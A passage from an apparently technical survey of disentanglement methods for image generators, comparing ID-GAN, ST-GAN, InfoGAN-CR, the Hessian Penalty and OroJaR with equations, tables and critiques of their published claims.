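Nie and colleagues also trained Semi-StyleGAN on CelebA at 256×256, using 40 yes-or-no attributes and labels for 0.5% of the images, or about 1,000 photographs and 40,000 labels. They judged the results only by eye, from rows of faces in which one attribute changes at a time. The chosen attributes changed as intended, but the background sometimes shifted slightly too. Their explanation is that unlabelled properties are entangled with the labelled attributes, a problem that Shu and colleagues' guarantees do not rule out.

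A second version, Semi-StyleGAN-fine, edits existing pictures, including ones unlike the training data. It replaces StyleGAN's low-resolution layers with a downscaled copy of the picture, 64 pixels a side in the experiments. The factor code controls only the higher-resolution layers, so a user can change fine features but not the layout, which the downscaled copy fixes. With 1% of labels, the model changed the lighting and colours in scenes where the arm stood in a new position and held a shape absent from training. This test, too, relied on visual inspection.

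### Factors that nobody has named

Semi-StyleGAN requires people to list every factor before training. Chrysos and colleagues object that labels for all the meaningful attributes may be impossible to get, although their own unlabelled method reuses two of Semi-StyleGAN's losses. Gabbay, Cohen and Hoshen (2021) make a stronger objection in *An Image is Worth More Than a Thousand Words*, arguing that no list of attributes such as age, gender and hair colour completely describes a face. In the Semi-StyleGAN paper, Nie and colleagues left datasets with only some factors labelled to future work.

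In earlier work on VAEs, *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) found that a very small number of labels was enough to choose a good model, and that training on the labels gave even better results. Both uses were surprisingly robust to noisy labels and to labels that covered only some factors.

Gabbay and colleagues retested the semi-supervised VAE on Shapes3D with 1,000 labels per attribute. It achieved a MIG of 0.75 with labels for every factor, but 0.08 with labels for only the three colours in the scene. The lower score is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding of robustness.

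Their alternative, ZeroDIM, represents the labelled attributes separately from everything else. A classifier predicts each attribute of interest. On images without a label, a penalty pushes the prediction towards one definite value, so that it carries little information about other factors. A residual code describes the rest of the image, and added noise and a size penalty limit how much information it can hold. The generator must reconstruct the image from the predicted attributes and the residual code.

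With 100 labels per attribute, ZeroDIM's MIG was 0.96 on Shapes3D, 0.48 on dSprites and 0.35 on Cars3D, a set of rendered cars. These scores cover only the labelled attributes. The other factors may remain mixed with one another, so a user can control the labelled attributes but may not be able to control the others separately.

### Labels from vision-language models

For photographs, Gabbay and colleagues replaced human labellers with CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. For each value of an attribute, a user writes a short phrase, such as "blond hair". CLIP ranks all the images by how well they match the phrase, and the top 1,000 receive that label. An image stays unlabelled for an attribute if it is in the top 1,000 for none of the attribute's phrases or for more than one. Glasses have three possible values, so at most 3,000 of FFHQ's 70,000 faces receive a label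 for that attribute.

ZeroDIM was trained on FFHQ at 256×256 with seven attributes and a generator modelled on StyleGAN2. Classifiers for 40 facial attributes were used to compare its side effects with those of StyleCLIP, which edits the images of an already trained StyleGAN according to a text description. When changing gender, ZeroDIM altered other attributes less (0.44 against 0.78), but it also changed gender itself less (0.20 against 0.57). When adding glasses, the two made changes of similar strength, but ZeroDIM had larger side effects (0.49 against 0.35), so its advantage depends on the attribute. ZeroDIM's list of attributes is also fixed at training, whereas StyleCLIP accepts new descriptions afterwards.

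This method doesn't require people to label faces, but CLIP's labels still provide information about individual images and derive from captions that people wrote. They therefore count as weak supervision under the test used for FineGAN's bounding boxes.

In *Graph-based Unsupervised Disentangled Representation Learning via Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o, a model that accepts both text and images, to score each attribute of a face from 0 to 5. From the scores for 1,500 images, they estimated how strongly each attribute predicts each of the others, and used the averages as starting values for a graph that connects the factors of a $\beta$-VAE. The model can thus represent age and white hair as related rather than independent. They call the method unsupervised, and they tested it only on 64×64 images.

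In *Controllable and Compositional Generation with Latent-Space Energy-Based Models*, Nie, Vahdat and Anandkumar (2021) used an existing StyleGAN and trained only an attribute classifier to guide the choice of latent code. They generated 1024×1024 images, including some with combinations of attributes absent from the training data.

Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, inserted a small autoencoder into a trained StyleGAN2. The autoencoder converts the vector $w$ into a list of named concepts, plus 40 unnamed numbers for everything else, and back into a vector for the generator. To edit a face, a user changes "not smiling" to "smiling" in the list. They trained the autoencoder only on generated images, which were labeled automatically.

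They compared three such sources on faces at 256×256, using eight concepts. Concept accuracy is how often the autoencoder's prediction of what an image shows matches a separate classifier's. Steerability is the percentage of images without a concept that the classifier labels as having it after the edit. The last column shows results for a slower editing method, which searches for a small change to $w$ for each image.

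| Source of labels | Concept accuracy | Steerability | Steerability with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no labelled images | 67.3% | 20.6% | 29.2% |
| CLIP with 128 labelled images | 76.1% | 21.5% | 38.7% |
| Classifiers trained on labelled photographs | 86.0% | 40.3% | 61.7% |

Adding 128 labelled images improved accuracy by almost nine percentage points and helped the search method, but barely affected direct edits. Labels from CLIP alone gave about half the steerability of labels from the supervised classifiers. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that steerability does not measure side effects, so an edit that adds a smile but also changes the hair colour still counts as a success.

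## Learning the distribution of codes from the data

Two methods from 2020, ID-GAN and ST-GAN, need neither the list of factors nor the labelled images that Semi-StyleGAN requires. They draw codes from a distribution fitted to the training images instead of from a fixed Gaussian. The hope is that this distribution is already organised by the factors that vary between images, and that the generator will learn the same organisation.

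### Why a fixed Gaussian fits badly

*Flexible Prior Distributions for Deep Generative Models* (2017) reports a search for the 20-number codes with which a GAN would best reproduce 1,024 real MNIST digits. With an untrained generator, the codes for different digits overlapped almost completely. After training, they formed clusters, and the ratio of the distance between clusters to the distance within them rose from 0.1 to 1.9. A single Gaussian has one peak, so it describes such clusters poorly.

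A richer distribution can improve the images. In *A Prior of a Googol Gaussians*, Kuznetsov, Polykovskiy and colleagues (2019) replaced the single Gaussian with a huge lattice of Gaussians, described by relatively few parameters, and obtained a better FID. StyleGAN's mapping network also learns the distribution of $w$, and Ojha and colleagues learned the probabilities of InfoGAN's categories.

But fitting the distribution better does not make the codes meaningful. As in the earlier portrait example, a generator can undo a rotation of its codes, and a program could learn the distribution of the rotated codes just as well. Any preference for the unmixed codes must come from how the program fits the distribution. For this, ID-GAN relies on the inductive biases of a VAE, and ST-GAN relies on a model of independent signals and several extra losses.

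### ID-GAN: a VAE finds the factors and a GAN draws them

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *High-Fidelity Synthesis with Disentangled Representation*, wanted to combine the strengths of two kinds of model. VAEs generally separated factors better than GANs did, but produced worse images. Their Information Distillation GAN (ID-GAN) therefore trains one of each, in sequence:

1. Train a $\beta$-VAE on images of 64×64 pixels. For each image $x$, its encoder gives a distribution $q_\phi(c \mid x)$ over a short code $c$, which has 20 numbers for photographs.
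2. Freeze the encoder.
3. To draw a code for the GAN, pick a training image at random and draw $c$ from the encoder's distribution for that image.
4. Draw a nuisance vector $s$, 256 random numbers that supply everything the code leaves out.
5. Train a generator $G(s,c)$ to produce realistic images from which the frozen encoder can recover $c$.

The third step amounts to sampling from the average of the encoder's distributions over all $N$ training images, $q_\phi(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_\phi(c \mid x_i)$. The objective is

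$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(D,G) - \lambda \mathcal{R}_{\text{ID}}(G),$$

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{ID}}(G) = H_{q_\phi}(c) + \mathbb{E}_{s,c}\big[\log q_\phi(c \mid G(s,c))\big].$$

The average is over codes and nuisance vectors drawn as in steps 3 and 4. The entropy $H_{q_\phi}(c)$ is constant because the encoder is frozen.

For example, the program draws a value of 1.2 for a code that controls the angle of the head. The generator produces a face, and the encoder estimates 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The log-probability of 1.2 is then $\tfrac12(0.3/0.3)^2 = 0.5$ lower than if the estimate had been exactly 1.2. Training adjusts the generator, but not the encoder, to reduce this loss.

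The formula has the same form as InfoGAN's bound on mutual information, but InfoGAN draws its codes from a distribution fixed in advance and trains its auxiliary network together with the generator.

Because the two models train separately, they can work at different resolutions. The encoder only accepts 64×64 images, so the program first shrinks any larger generated image. For a 1024×1024 face, each pixel the encoder receives corresponds to a block of 256 pixels in the original. Working at this low resolution means the method needs little compute, but $c$ cannot represent details that are too small to survive at 64×64.

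### The argument from KL divergence

Lee and colleagues explain ID-GAN's advantage over InfoGAN by the direction of a KL divergence, which changes when its two distributions swap places. They rewrite InfoGAN's term and the VAE's penalty as

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{Info}} = -\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p(c) \,\|\, q_\phi(c \mid G(s,c)))\big],$$

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{VAE}} = -\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(q_\phi(c \mid x) \,\|\, p(c))\big].$$

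The divergence in the first formula is forward because the prior $p(c)$ comes first. A forward divergence is very large if the second distribution is close to zero anywhere the first is not, so $q_\phi$ has to cover every code the prior can produce. Lee and colleagues conclude that training pushes InfoGAN to use every code for some factor, even when there are more codes than factors. The VAE uses the reverse divergence. If its encoder returns the prior for a surplus code regardless of the image, the penalty for that code is zero, so the VAE can leave it unused.

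The appendix shows that ID-GAN's term also uses the forward divergence. Lee and colleagues consider this harmless because the term trains only the generator. The encoder has already learned from real images under the reverse divergence.

The rewriting contains a mistake, however. The values of $q_\phi(c \mid G(s,c))$ for different $c$ do not form a probability distribution, because the image changes along with $c$. If there are ten equally likely categories and the network recovers each one perfectly, each value is 1 and they add up to 10. InfoGAN's bound is then $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, but the negative of a KL divergence can never exceed zero. The argument about covering every code therefore does not follow from the formula.

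The paper's conclusion is still plausible on a simpler argument, because each additional code that the auxiliary network can recover raises InfoGAN's bound. The paper also makes a second argument that does not depend on the formula. InfoGAN's auxiliary network learns from generated images, whereas ID-GAN's encoder learns from real ones. If InfoGAN's generator omits some kinds of image, the auxiliary network may therefore never learn the factors in which they differ.

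### Scores on dSprites

The main test of the two-step design used dSprites. The end-to-end version of ID-GAN instead trains the encoder and the GAN at the same time. VAE-GAN, an earlier combination of a VAE and a GAN, adds a discriminator to the VAE.

| Model | FactorVAE score | MIG | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta$-VAE | 0.65 | 0.28 | 37.75 |
| VAE-GAN | 0.46 | 0.13 | 33.54 |
| ID-GAN, end-to-end | 0.50 | 0.13 | 3.18 |
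| ID-GAN, two steps | 0.65 | 0.28 | 2.00 |

Training everything together improved the images but halved MIG. Lee and colleagues suggest that the discriminator relies on fine details to recognise generated images, which pushes the encoder to represent those details instead of the main factors.

The two-step ID-GAN and the $\beta$-VAE have identical disentanglement scores because the scores evaluate the same frozen encoder. The scores would be the same even if the code had no effect on the generator's images. The table therefore shows that a GAN can produce much better images from a VAE's codes, but not that each code controls one factor in those images. Nie and colleagues had found that an encoder can disentangle factors even when the generator does not.

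On a version of dSprites with coloured shapes, MIG was 0.32 for the $\beta$-VAE and 0.37 for FactorVAE, but only 0.01 for InfoGAN and 0.04 for InfoGAN-CR. InfoGAN-CR had reached 0.37 on plain dSprites in its designers' own tests. Colour makes the task harder, and the GANs in this comparison also had no noise vector, so their ten codes had to account for all the variation in the images.

ID-GAN did not always improve the images, either. On sprites with random noise in the background, its FID was 12.42 when it used the $\beta$-VAE's codes, compared with 3.46 for the $\beta$-VAE itself.

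### From small faces to large ones

A test on CelebA at 128×128 gives more direct evidence about the generator. It compared three GANs that used codes from the same $\beta$-VAE, which was trained on 64×64 images. The first had no term connecting the code to the image, the second was a conditional GAN, whose discriminator receives the image and the code together, and the third was ID-GAN. To check whether the images reflected their codes, Lee and colleagues used GILBO, a bound on mutual information that relies on a separately trained encoder. Higher values are better, and they can be negative because the constant entropy term is omitted.

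| Model | FID | GILBO |
|---|---|---|
| No term for the code | 5.75 | −20.40 |
| Conditional GAN | 7.07 | −7.57 |
| ID-GAN | 6.61 | −0.19 |

ID-GAN's images followed their codes most closely but were slightly lower in quality. With the conditional GAN, changing only the nuisance vector could alter the person's gender or hairstyle. GILBO measures the code as a whole, though, so it cannot show whether changing one number in the code changes only the pose.

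On ordinary photographs at 64×64, ID-GAN's FID was close to a plain GAN's (4.08 against 3.34 on CelebA, and 14.96 against 14.62 on cars). The $\beta$-VAE scored 166.01 on CelebA and 235.32 on cars. Lee and colleagues used bounding boxes to crop the cars, so that experiment includes some weak supervision even though neither model's loss uses labels.

In 256×256-pixel face images, varying a single number in $c$ changed broad properties such as head direction, skin colour and hair structure. Varying the nuisance vector changed expression, skin texture and identity. The clearer images also made the codes easier to interpret, and one feature that was ambiguous in the VAE's blurry output turned out to be the style of a cap.

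The largest experiment used CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 face photographs at 1024×1024 pixels. Lee and colleagues present randomly generated faces, along with rows of faces in which only one number in $c$ changes. They judge that features such as head direction and hair style change while the person's identity stays the same. They report no scores for image quality or control in this experiment, and no ratings by other people. The images show that a code learned from tiny pictures can control a very large one, but the experiment did not measure how often changing a single number changes only one feature.

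The user also gains control over only part of the face. Expression and identity depend on the 256 numbers of the nuisance vector, and nothing in the objective separates those numbers from one another.

### ST-GAN: codes from the discriminator's features

Chrysos and colleagues object that ID-GAN needs two rounds of training and uses the learned code as only part of the generator's input. Their method, ST-GAN (short for self-training GAN), learns the distribution of codes while the GAN is training and draws the generator's entire input from that distribution. The discriminator's features determine the codes, the codes determine the generated images, and those images help train the discriminator.

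A learned linear layer maps the activations in the discriminator's second-to-last layer for a real image $x$ to a feature vector $\Phi(x)$.

**Moments.** ST-GAN then averages products of these features over many images. A second-order moment is the average product of two features, and a third-order moment, the highest order ST-GAN uses, is the average product of three. These averages can reveal how hidden signals combined to produce the features. *Efficient Tensor Decomposition* (2020) credits this approach, the method of moments, to Pearson, and warns that estimates of very high-order moments are unreliable without large amounts of data.

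**Factorisation.** The third-order moments form a tensor, a three-dimensional table of numbers. Training looks for $R$ vectors $a_j$ and weights $\lambda_j$ that reproduce both tables:

$$M_1 + w_1 M_2 \approx \sum_{j=1}^{R} \lambda_j\, a_j \otimes a_j,$$

$$T_1 + \sum_{k=2}^{5} w_k T_k \approx \sum_{j=1}^{R} \lambda_j\, a_j \otimes a_j \otimes a_j.$$

$M_1$ and $T_1$ are the moments, and the other terms are products of lower-order averages. The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. If $w_1 = -1$, the left side of the first equation is the ordinary covariance. The usual third-order formula has weights of −1, −1, −1 and 2, but ST-GAN learns the weights. The loss $\mathcal{L}_l$ is the squared difference between the two sides, plus a penalty meant to keep the vectors perpendicular.

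In their independent component model, Chrysos and colleagues assume that the features $y$ are a linear mixture of independent signals $h$ with added Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, so $y = Mh + \epsilon$. The weighted vectors $\lambda_j a_j$ form the mixing matrix $M$, and the signals $h$ are the latent codes.

The third-order moments are essential here. Suppose two independent signals $h_1$ and $h_2$ have mean 0, variance 1 and a third moment of 1, so their distributions are lopsided. Now mix them:

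$$y_1 = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad y_2 = \frac{h_1 - h_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The mixtures also have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, so their second-order moments are the same as those of the original signals. But the average of $h_1 h_2^2$ is 0, while the average of $y_1 y_2^2$ is $1/\sqrt 2 \approx 0.71$. The rotation therefore changes the third-order moments, which it would not do if the signals were Gaussian. *Sample Complexity Analysis for Learning Overcomplete Latent Variable Models through Tensor Methods* (2014) explains how factorising suitably adjusted moments recovers the parameters of independent component models and several others.

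This result applies only partly to ST-GAN. The theory requires observations to be linear mixtures of independent signals, but nothing ensures that pose and hair colour combine linearly in a discriminator's features. The features also keep changing, because the discriminator, the linear layer and the factorisation all train together. The third-order terms vanish for any signal with a symmetric distribution, such as the angle of a head that turns left as often as right.

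**Sampling.** To obtain a code, the program starts from a real image, subtracts Gaussian noise from its features and multiplies the result by the pseudo-inverse of $M$. It then scales the code's values to between −1 and 1. ID-GAN also draws codes by encoding training images with some randomness. The program divides the code's 50 numbers among the generator's layers, with the first group going to the first layer. This is another inductive bias, similar to StyleGAN's separation of coarse and fine styles.

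**The switch from Gaussian codes.** An untrained discriminator has no useful features, so the method depends heavily on how training begins. For the first 200 iterations, ST-GAN is an ordinary GAN with Gaussian codes. The factorisation then begins, and the remaining losses join at 2,000 iterations. The generator's input changes gradually from a Gaussian sample $h_p$ to a learned code $h_l$:

$$h = \kappa h_l + (1-\kappa) h_p.$$

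The weight $\kappa$ starts at 0 and reaches 1 after 8,000 iterations. When $\kappa = 0.5$, for example, a learned value of 0.6 and a Gaussian value of −0.2 give an input of 0.2.

**Predicting which number changed.** Nothing so far forces each of the 50 numbers in a code to have a distinct effect. So the program copies a code, changes one number and generates an image from each version. The "masking loss" $\mathcal{L}_m$ rewards correctly predicting, from the features of the two images, which number changed. The loss is $\ln 50 \approx 3.91$ for random guessing and close to zero for a confident correct answer. If a number has no effect on the image, a change to it can't be identified. But two numbers can be easy to tell apart and still mix factors, for instance if one turns the head right and darkens the hair while the other turns it right and lightens the hair.

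The complete loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{gan}} + \sum_{i \in \{l,\,s,\,c,\,m\}} \gamma_i\, \mathcal{L}_i,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_s$ and $\mathcal{L}_c$ are the smoothing and code-reconstruction losses from Semi-StyleGAN. The weight of the masking loss rises from 1 to 100 during training, while $\gamma_l$ is 1 and the other two are 0.1.

### ST-GAN on faces and cars

Chrysos and colleagues trained on 160,000 faces from CelebA and 12,000 photographs of cars, all at 64×64 pixels. They altered one code at a time and used MAE and LPIPS to measure how much the image changed, counting larger changes as better. GAN-Inj feeds the code into every layer of the generator, and GAN-H has the same layered generator as ST-GAN. ST-GAN-VAE replaces the independent component model with a VAE.

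| Model | MAE, faces | MAE, cars | LPIPS, faces | LPIPS, cars | FID, faces | FID, cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-GAN | 0.265 | 0.271 | 0.040 | 0.057 | 25.21 | 12.96 |
| ST-GAN-VAE | 0.166 | 0.207 | 0.027 | 0.041 | 23.95 | 14.19 |
| GAN | 0.169 | 0.243 | 0.024 | 0.061 | 23.21 | 23.96 |
| GAN-Inj | 0.179 | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.049 | 20.07 | 15.06 |
| GAN-H | 0.178 | 0.218 | 0.024 | 0.042 | 21.17 | 12.13 |
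| VAE | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 91.20 | 120.02 |

On faces, changing one code altered the image 57% more in ST-GAN than in the plain GAN as measured by MAE, and 67% more by LPIPS. ST-GAN's FID was slightly worse. Based on GAN-H's scores, the layered generator alone does not explain the larger changes. When a VAE replaced the independent component model, the advantage in MAE disappeared.

The results for cars are less favourable. The plain GAN has a higher LPIPS than ST-GAN (0.061 against 0.057), although Chrysos and colleagues write that ST-GAN beats every baseline on both MAE and LPIPS. They also write that the full model outperforms every version with a loss removed. This is true of FID, but on cars all four reduced versions had a higher LPIPS than the full model, and three had a higher MAE. One of these three lacked the masking loss, which is meant to give each code a recognisable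 effect.

Some of the gains may come from differences in scale. The test moves a code by up to 1, which is half the range of ST-GAN's codes but only a quarter of the range in which most standard Gaussian codes lie (−2 to 2). Chrysos and colleagues do not say whether they rescaled the baselines' codes.

A larger change may not be more selective, so the evidence for disentanglement is selected rows of images. In these, changing a number from the first group alters the pose of a face or car, and changing one from the second alters hair or car colour. Single codes in the plain GAN had almost no visible effect. These examples suggest that ST-GAN learned some useful controls, but they don't show how many of the 50 numbers behave this way.

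The comparison includes no other GAN designed for disentanglement, such as InfoGAN or ID-GAN. ID-GAN's FID of 4.08 on 64×64 faces is not directly comparable with ST-GAN's 25.21. The plain GANs in the two papers scored 3.34 and 23.21, so the experimental set-ups clearly differ. Chrysos and colleagues criticise earlier methods because different runs can find different factors, but they give no results for repeated runs of ST-GAN.

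### Was ST-GAN the first?

Chrysos and colleagues introduced ST-GAN at the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks in 2021 as "the first fully unsupervised approach to controllable generation with GANs through self-training". The claim would be wrong without the words "through self-training", because InfoGAN had learned controls for the rotation and width of digits from images alone in 2016. Jeon and colleagues also call InfoGAN fully unsupervised. InfoGAN's results depended on choosing good runs and the right number of codes, but ST-GAN has hyperparameters and selected examples too.

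The part about self-training is easier to defend, although *Diverse Image Generation via Self-Conditioned GANs* (2020) described a closely related method a month earlier. That method groups real images by their features in the discriminator and uses the groups as class labels for the GAN, updating them periodically as the discriminator improves. This is the same kind of feedback loop, but it uses one category per image instead of 50 continuous codes, and it was meant to make the images more varied. ST-GAN's narrower novelty is running such a loop with an independent component model and tensor factorisation.

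### Other learned distributions

IB-GAN, which Jeon and colleagues presented in 2021, learns its distribution inside the generator. A small network $e(r \mid z)$ turns Gaussian noise $z$ into a distribution over a second code $r$, and the generator makes the image from $r$. Another network, $q$, then tries to recover $z$ from the image. Training rewards

$$\mathbb{E}[\log q(z \mid x)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(e(r \mid z) \,\|\, m(r)\big),$$

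where $m(r)$ is a standard Gaussian. The first term is InfoGAN's. The second limits how much information $r$ can carry about $z$, as the KL penalty does in a VAE. With $\beta = 0$ there is no limit, and with a very large $\beta$ the image reveals nothing about $z$.

On dSprites, IB-GAN's FactorVAE score was 0.80, compared with 0.61 for InfoGAN, 0.69 for a $\beta$-VAE and 0.81 for FactorVAE. IB-GAN's FID on CelebA was 7.4, slightly better than the plain GAN's 8.4. Unlike ID-GAN, it needed only one round of training. But Jeon and colleagues chose the value of $\beta$ that gave the best disentanglement score, and computing that score requires labels. The score again measures how well the model infers factors from images.

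A distribution that fits the data closely will also copy its correlations. *SC2GAN* (2023) examines this problem in StyleGAN's $\mathcal{W}$ space, where combinations of attributes that are rare in the training photographs have few codes. If most people with glasses in the photographs are old, a direction that adds glasses may also add age. *SC2GAN* proposes generating images for the sparse regions and mapping them back into the latent space to rebalance it. ID-GAN and ST-GAN face the same risk because they compute their codes from training images.

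*StyleGenes* (2023) replaces StyleGAN's mapping network with a discrete distribution. *eXact-Prior Variational Autoencoder (X-VAE)* (2026) learns the distribution of codes for a VAE from the data. It trains an ordinary autoencoder, fits a Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians to its codes, and uses the result as the VAE's fixed prior.

*Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended ID-GAN's combination of models to diffusion. Its method, CL-Dis, trains a diffusion model to rebuild images from a code of 512 numbers, and a distillation loss pulls this code towards that of a $\beta$-VAE. Unlike in ID-GAN, the VAE keeps learning. The diffusion model's progress in removing noise from an image sets how much information the VAE's code may carry.

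On Shapes3D, CL-Dis scored 0.952 on the FactorVAE metric, compared with 0.840 for the FactorVAE model and 0.587 for InfoGAN-CR. Jin and colleagues describe the adjustment of the VAE as automatic, but its starting value and upper limit must still be set by hand. On rendered cars, different choices of these values gave scores from 0.689 to 0.794.

Jin and colleagues proposed a measure for faces that needs no labels. It uses optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of an image has moved between two pictures. After changing a code, they divide the number of points that moved more than half as far as the fastest-moving point by the number that moved less, so lower is better. The average was 0.018 for CL-Dis and 0.161 for the diffusion model without the VAE. This ratio comes closer to measuring selectivity than the size of a change does, because a code that disturbs the whole picture scores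 badly. But it favours small, local movements. A code that turns the head would score poorly even if it changed nothing else, and a code that both closes the eyes and opens the mouth could score well.

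## Training penalties that give each code its own effect

ID-GAN and ST-GAN change where the generator's codes come from. Other methods draw codes from a fixed distribution and add a loss term or architectural constraint that encourages the codes to have separate effects. These methods train on images alone, so each relies on an assumption about how real factors change an image.

### InfoGAN-CR: which code do two images share?

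InfoGAN requires its codes to be recoverable from a single image. InfoGAN-CR, the variant from *InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality*, adds a task that uses pairs of images:

1. Pick one of the $k$ codes at random and draw a value for it.
2. Give both images that value, and draw the other codes separately for each image.
3. Generate the two images.
4. Ask a network $H$ which code they share.

On dSprites, if the shared code controls size, the two shapes have the same size but may differ in position, rotation and type. The contrastive term is the average log-probability that $H$ gives to the correct code $i$:

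$$\mathcal{L}_c = \mathbb{E}[\log H_i(x, x')]$$

With five codes, random guessing gives a value of $-\ln 5 \approx -1.61$ and perfect recognition gives 0. $H$ and the generator are both trained to increase this value, in addition to optimizing InfoGAN's usual terms.

The task is hard when an unshared code takes similar values in both images. Lin and colleagues therefore start with easy pairs, in which every unshared code must differ by at least 1.9. If codes run from −1 to 1, as in InfoGAN, such a code might be −0.97 in one image and 0.95 in the other. After 120,000 batches, they reduce the minimum gap to 0, which allows any values. On dSprites, this curriculum gave better FactorVAE scores than keeping the minimum gap at either 1.9 or 0 throughout.

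| Model on dSprites (64×64) | FactorVAE score | DCI | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoGAN, earlier published result | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| InfoGAN, modified | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| InfoGAN-CR | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| FactorVAE, penalty weight 20 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

Most of the rise in FactorVAE score over the earlier result came from stabilizing InfoGAN's training. The contrastive term added 0.06 to the FactorVAE score and 0.15 to MIG. Lin and colleagues used labels to choose the settings for this comparison, and the comparison does not include FID. In Nie and colleagues' tests, InfoGAN-CR's images were far less realistic than Info-StyleGAN's.

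A perfect $H$ would not rule out entanglement. In the rotated portrait example, sharing the first code keeps the sum of pose and hair colour constant. A network that can measure both properties can recognise a constant sum as well as a constant pose. If the codes can be recovered exactly from every image, the best possible $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the same for both generators. Any preference for unmixed factors must therefore come from the networks and their training, perhaps because a constant pose is easier to learn to recognise.

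The method also assumes that a separate number can describe each factor. Rotating a teapot about three axes breaks this assumption, because the result depends on the order of the rotations. Lin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that current methods, including theirs, failed to disentangle the full range of 3D rotations. Zhu and colleagues found that InfoGAN-CR mixed lighting with smiling in 128×128 images of celebrity faces.

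### The Hessian Penalty: effects that do not interact

Peebles, Peebles and colleagues (2020), in *The Hessian Penalty*, proposed that the effect of changing one code should not depend on the values of the others. Let $G$ be one number in the generator's output, such as the brightness of a pixel. Its Hessian $H$ is the table of second derivatives, and the penalty is the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries:

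$$\mathcal{L}_H = \sum_{i \neq j} H_{ij}^2, \qquad H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 G}{\partial z_i\, \partial z_j}$$

Take $G(x,y) = x^2 + xy$. Its derivative with respect to $x$ is $2x + y$, so the effect of raising $x$ depends on $y$. The Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the penalty is $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$. Without the $xy$ term it would be zero.

A generator with 512 codes has 261,632 off-diagonal entries for every output, too many to compute during training. Peebles and colleagues estimate their sum of squares with random vectors $v$ whose entries are −1 or +1 with equal probability. Expanding the product gives

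$$v^\top H v = \sum_i H_{ii} v_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} H_{ij} v_i v_j.$$

Since $v_i^2 = 1$, the first sum is the same for every $v$ and contributes nothing to the variance. Each product $v_i v_j$ in the second sum has mean 0 and variance 1, and products for different pairs are uncorrelated. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(v^\top H v) = \sum_{i<j} (2H_{ij})^2 = 2\mathcal{L}_H,$$

since $\mathcal{L}_H$ counts every pair of codes twice.

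In the example, $v^\top H v$ is 4 for $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and 0 for $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. The mean is 2 and the variance is 4, twice the penalty. The penalty's weight can absorb the factor of two.

The program does not need to compute $H$ to get these values. It runs the generator at three nearby points:

$$v^\top H v \approx \frac{G(z+\epsilon v) - 2G(z) + G(z-\epsilon v)}{\epsilon^2}$$

At $(x,y) = (1,1)$, with $v = (1,1)$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this is $(2.42 - 4 + 1.62)/0.01 = 4$, as expected. Peebles and colleagues usually draw only two vectors per step. In the example, the estimated variance is then 0 or 8 with equal probability, so it is noisy but averages 4.

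Peebles and colleagues compute the penalty for each number in an image and use the largest result. In practice, they apply the penalty to features in the generator's intermediate layers.

The penalty is based on the assumption that the effects of real factors add up, but this is false for pose and hair colour. Turning the head moves the hair to different pixels, so the pixels that change when the hair is lightened depend on the pose. The two factors therefore interact at the pixel level, even in a perfectly disentangled generator.

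### OroJaR: changes at right angles

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation*, compare the changes themselves. Their method, OroJaR, measures how a small step in each code alters all the features in a layer. It then penalises any overlap between these changes:

$$\mathcal{L}_J = \sum_d \sum_{i\neq j} \left( \frac{\partial G_d}{\partial z_i}^{\!\top} \frac{\partial G_d}{\partial z_j} \right)^2$$

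Here $G_d$ is the output of layer $d$. If $J$ is the matrix whose columns are these changes, the random-vector estimate works as before, with $J^\top J$ in place of $H$. It takes less computation because $v^\top J^\top J v = \|Jv\|^2$, and the program can approximate $Jv$ by running the generator at two points instead of three.

Two generators of two-pixel images show how the conditions can disagree. An ideal generator would have zero in both columns.

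| Image | Mixed second derivative | Inner product of the two changes |
|---|---|---|
| $(x+y,\; y)$ | $(0, 0)$ | 1 |
| $(x\cos y,\; x\sin y)$ | $(-\sin y,\; \cos y)$ | 0 |

The first image satisfies the Hessian condition but violates OroJaR's. A linear generator always has a mixed derivative of zero. If pose and hair colour affected a portrait linearly, the Hessian Penalty therefore could not detect a rotation that mixed their codes. OroJaR could, unless the two factors changed the pixels equally strongly.

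The second image satisfies OroJaR's condition but violates the Hessian one. The two conditions also give different results for a white disc whose position and size vary. Moving the disc right brightens its right edge and darkens its left, while enlarging it brightens both. The products of these changes at the two edges cancel, so separate codes for position and size satisfy OroJaR's condition. The Hessian Penalty applies to each output separately, and the edges still show an interaction. Wei and colleagues regard this as OroJaR's main advantage for factors such as shape, size and rotation, which alter the same parts of an image.

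They also argue that OroJaR indirectly pushes the off-diagonal second derivatives towards zero, but the second image is a counterexample. They write the squared mixed derivative as several inner products divided by the product of two small steps. The inner products approach zero as the steps shrink, but so does the divisor, so the ratio can stay well above zero.

OroJaR's assumption fails when two factors change the image in similar ways. Suppose a lamp stands to one side of a face. Turning the face towards the lamp and making the lamp brighter both lighten the same cheek, so the two changes overlap even though pose and lighting are different factors.

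### Tests of the two penalties

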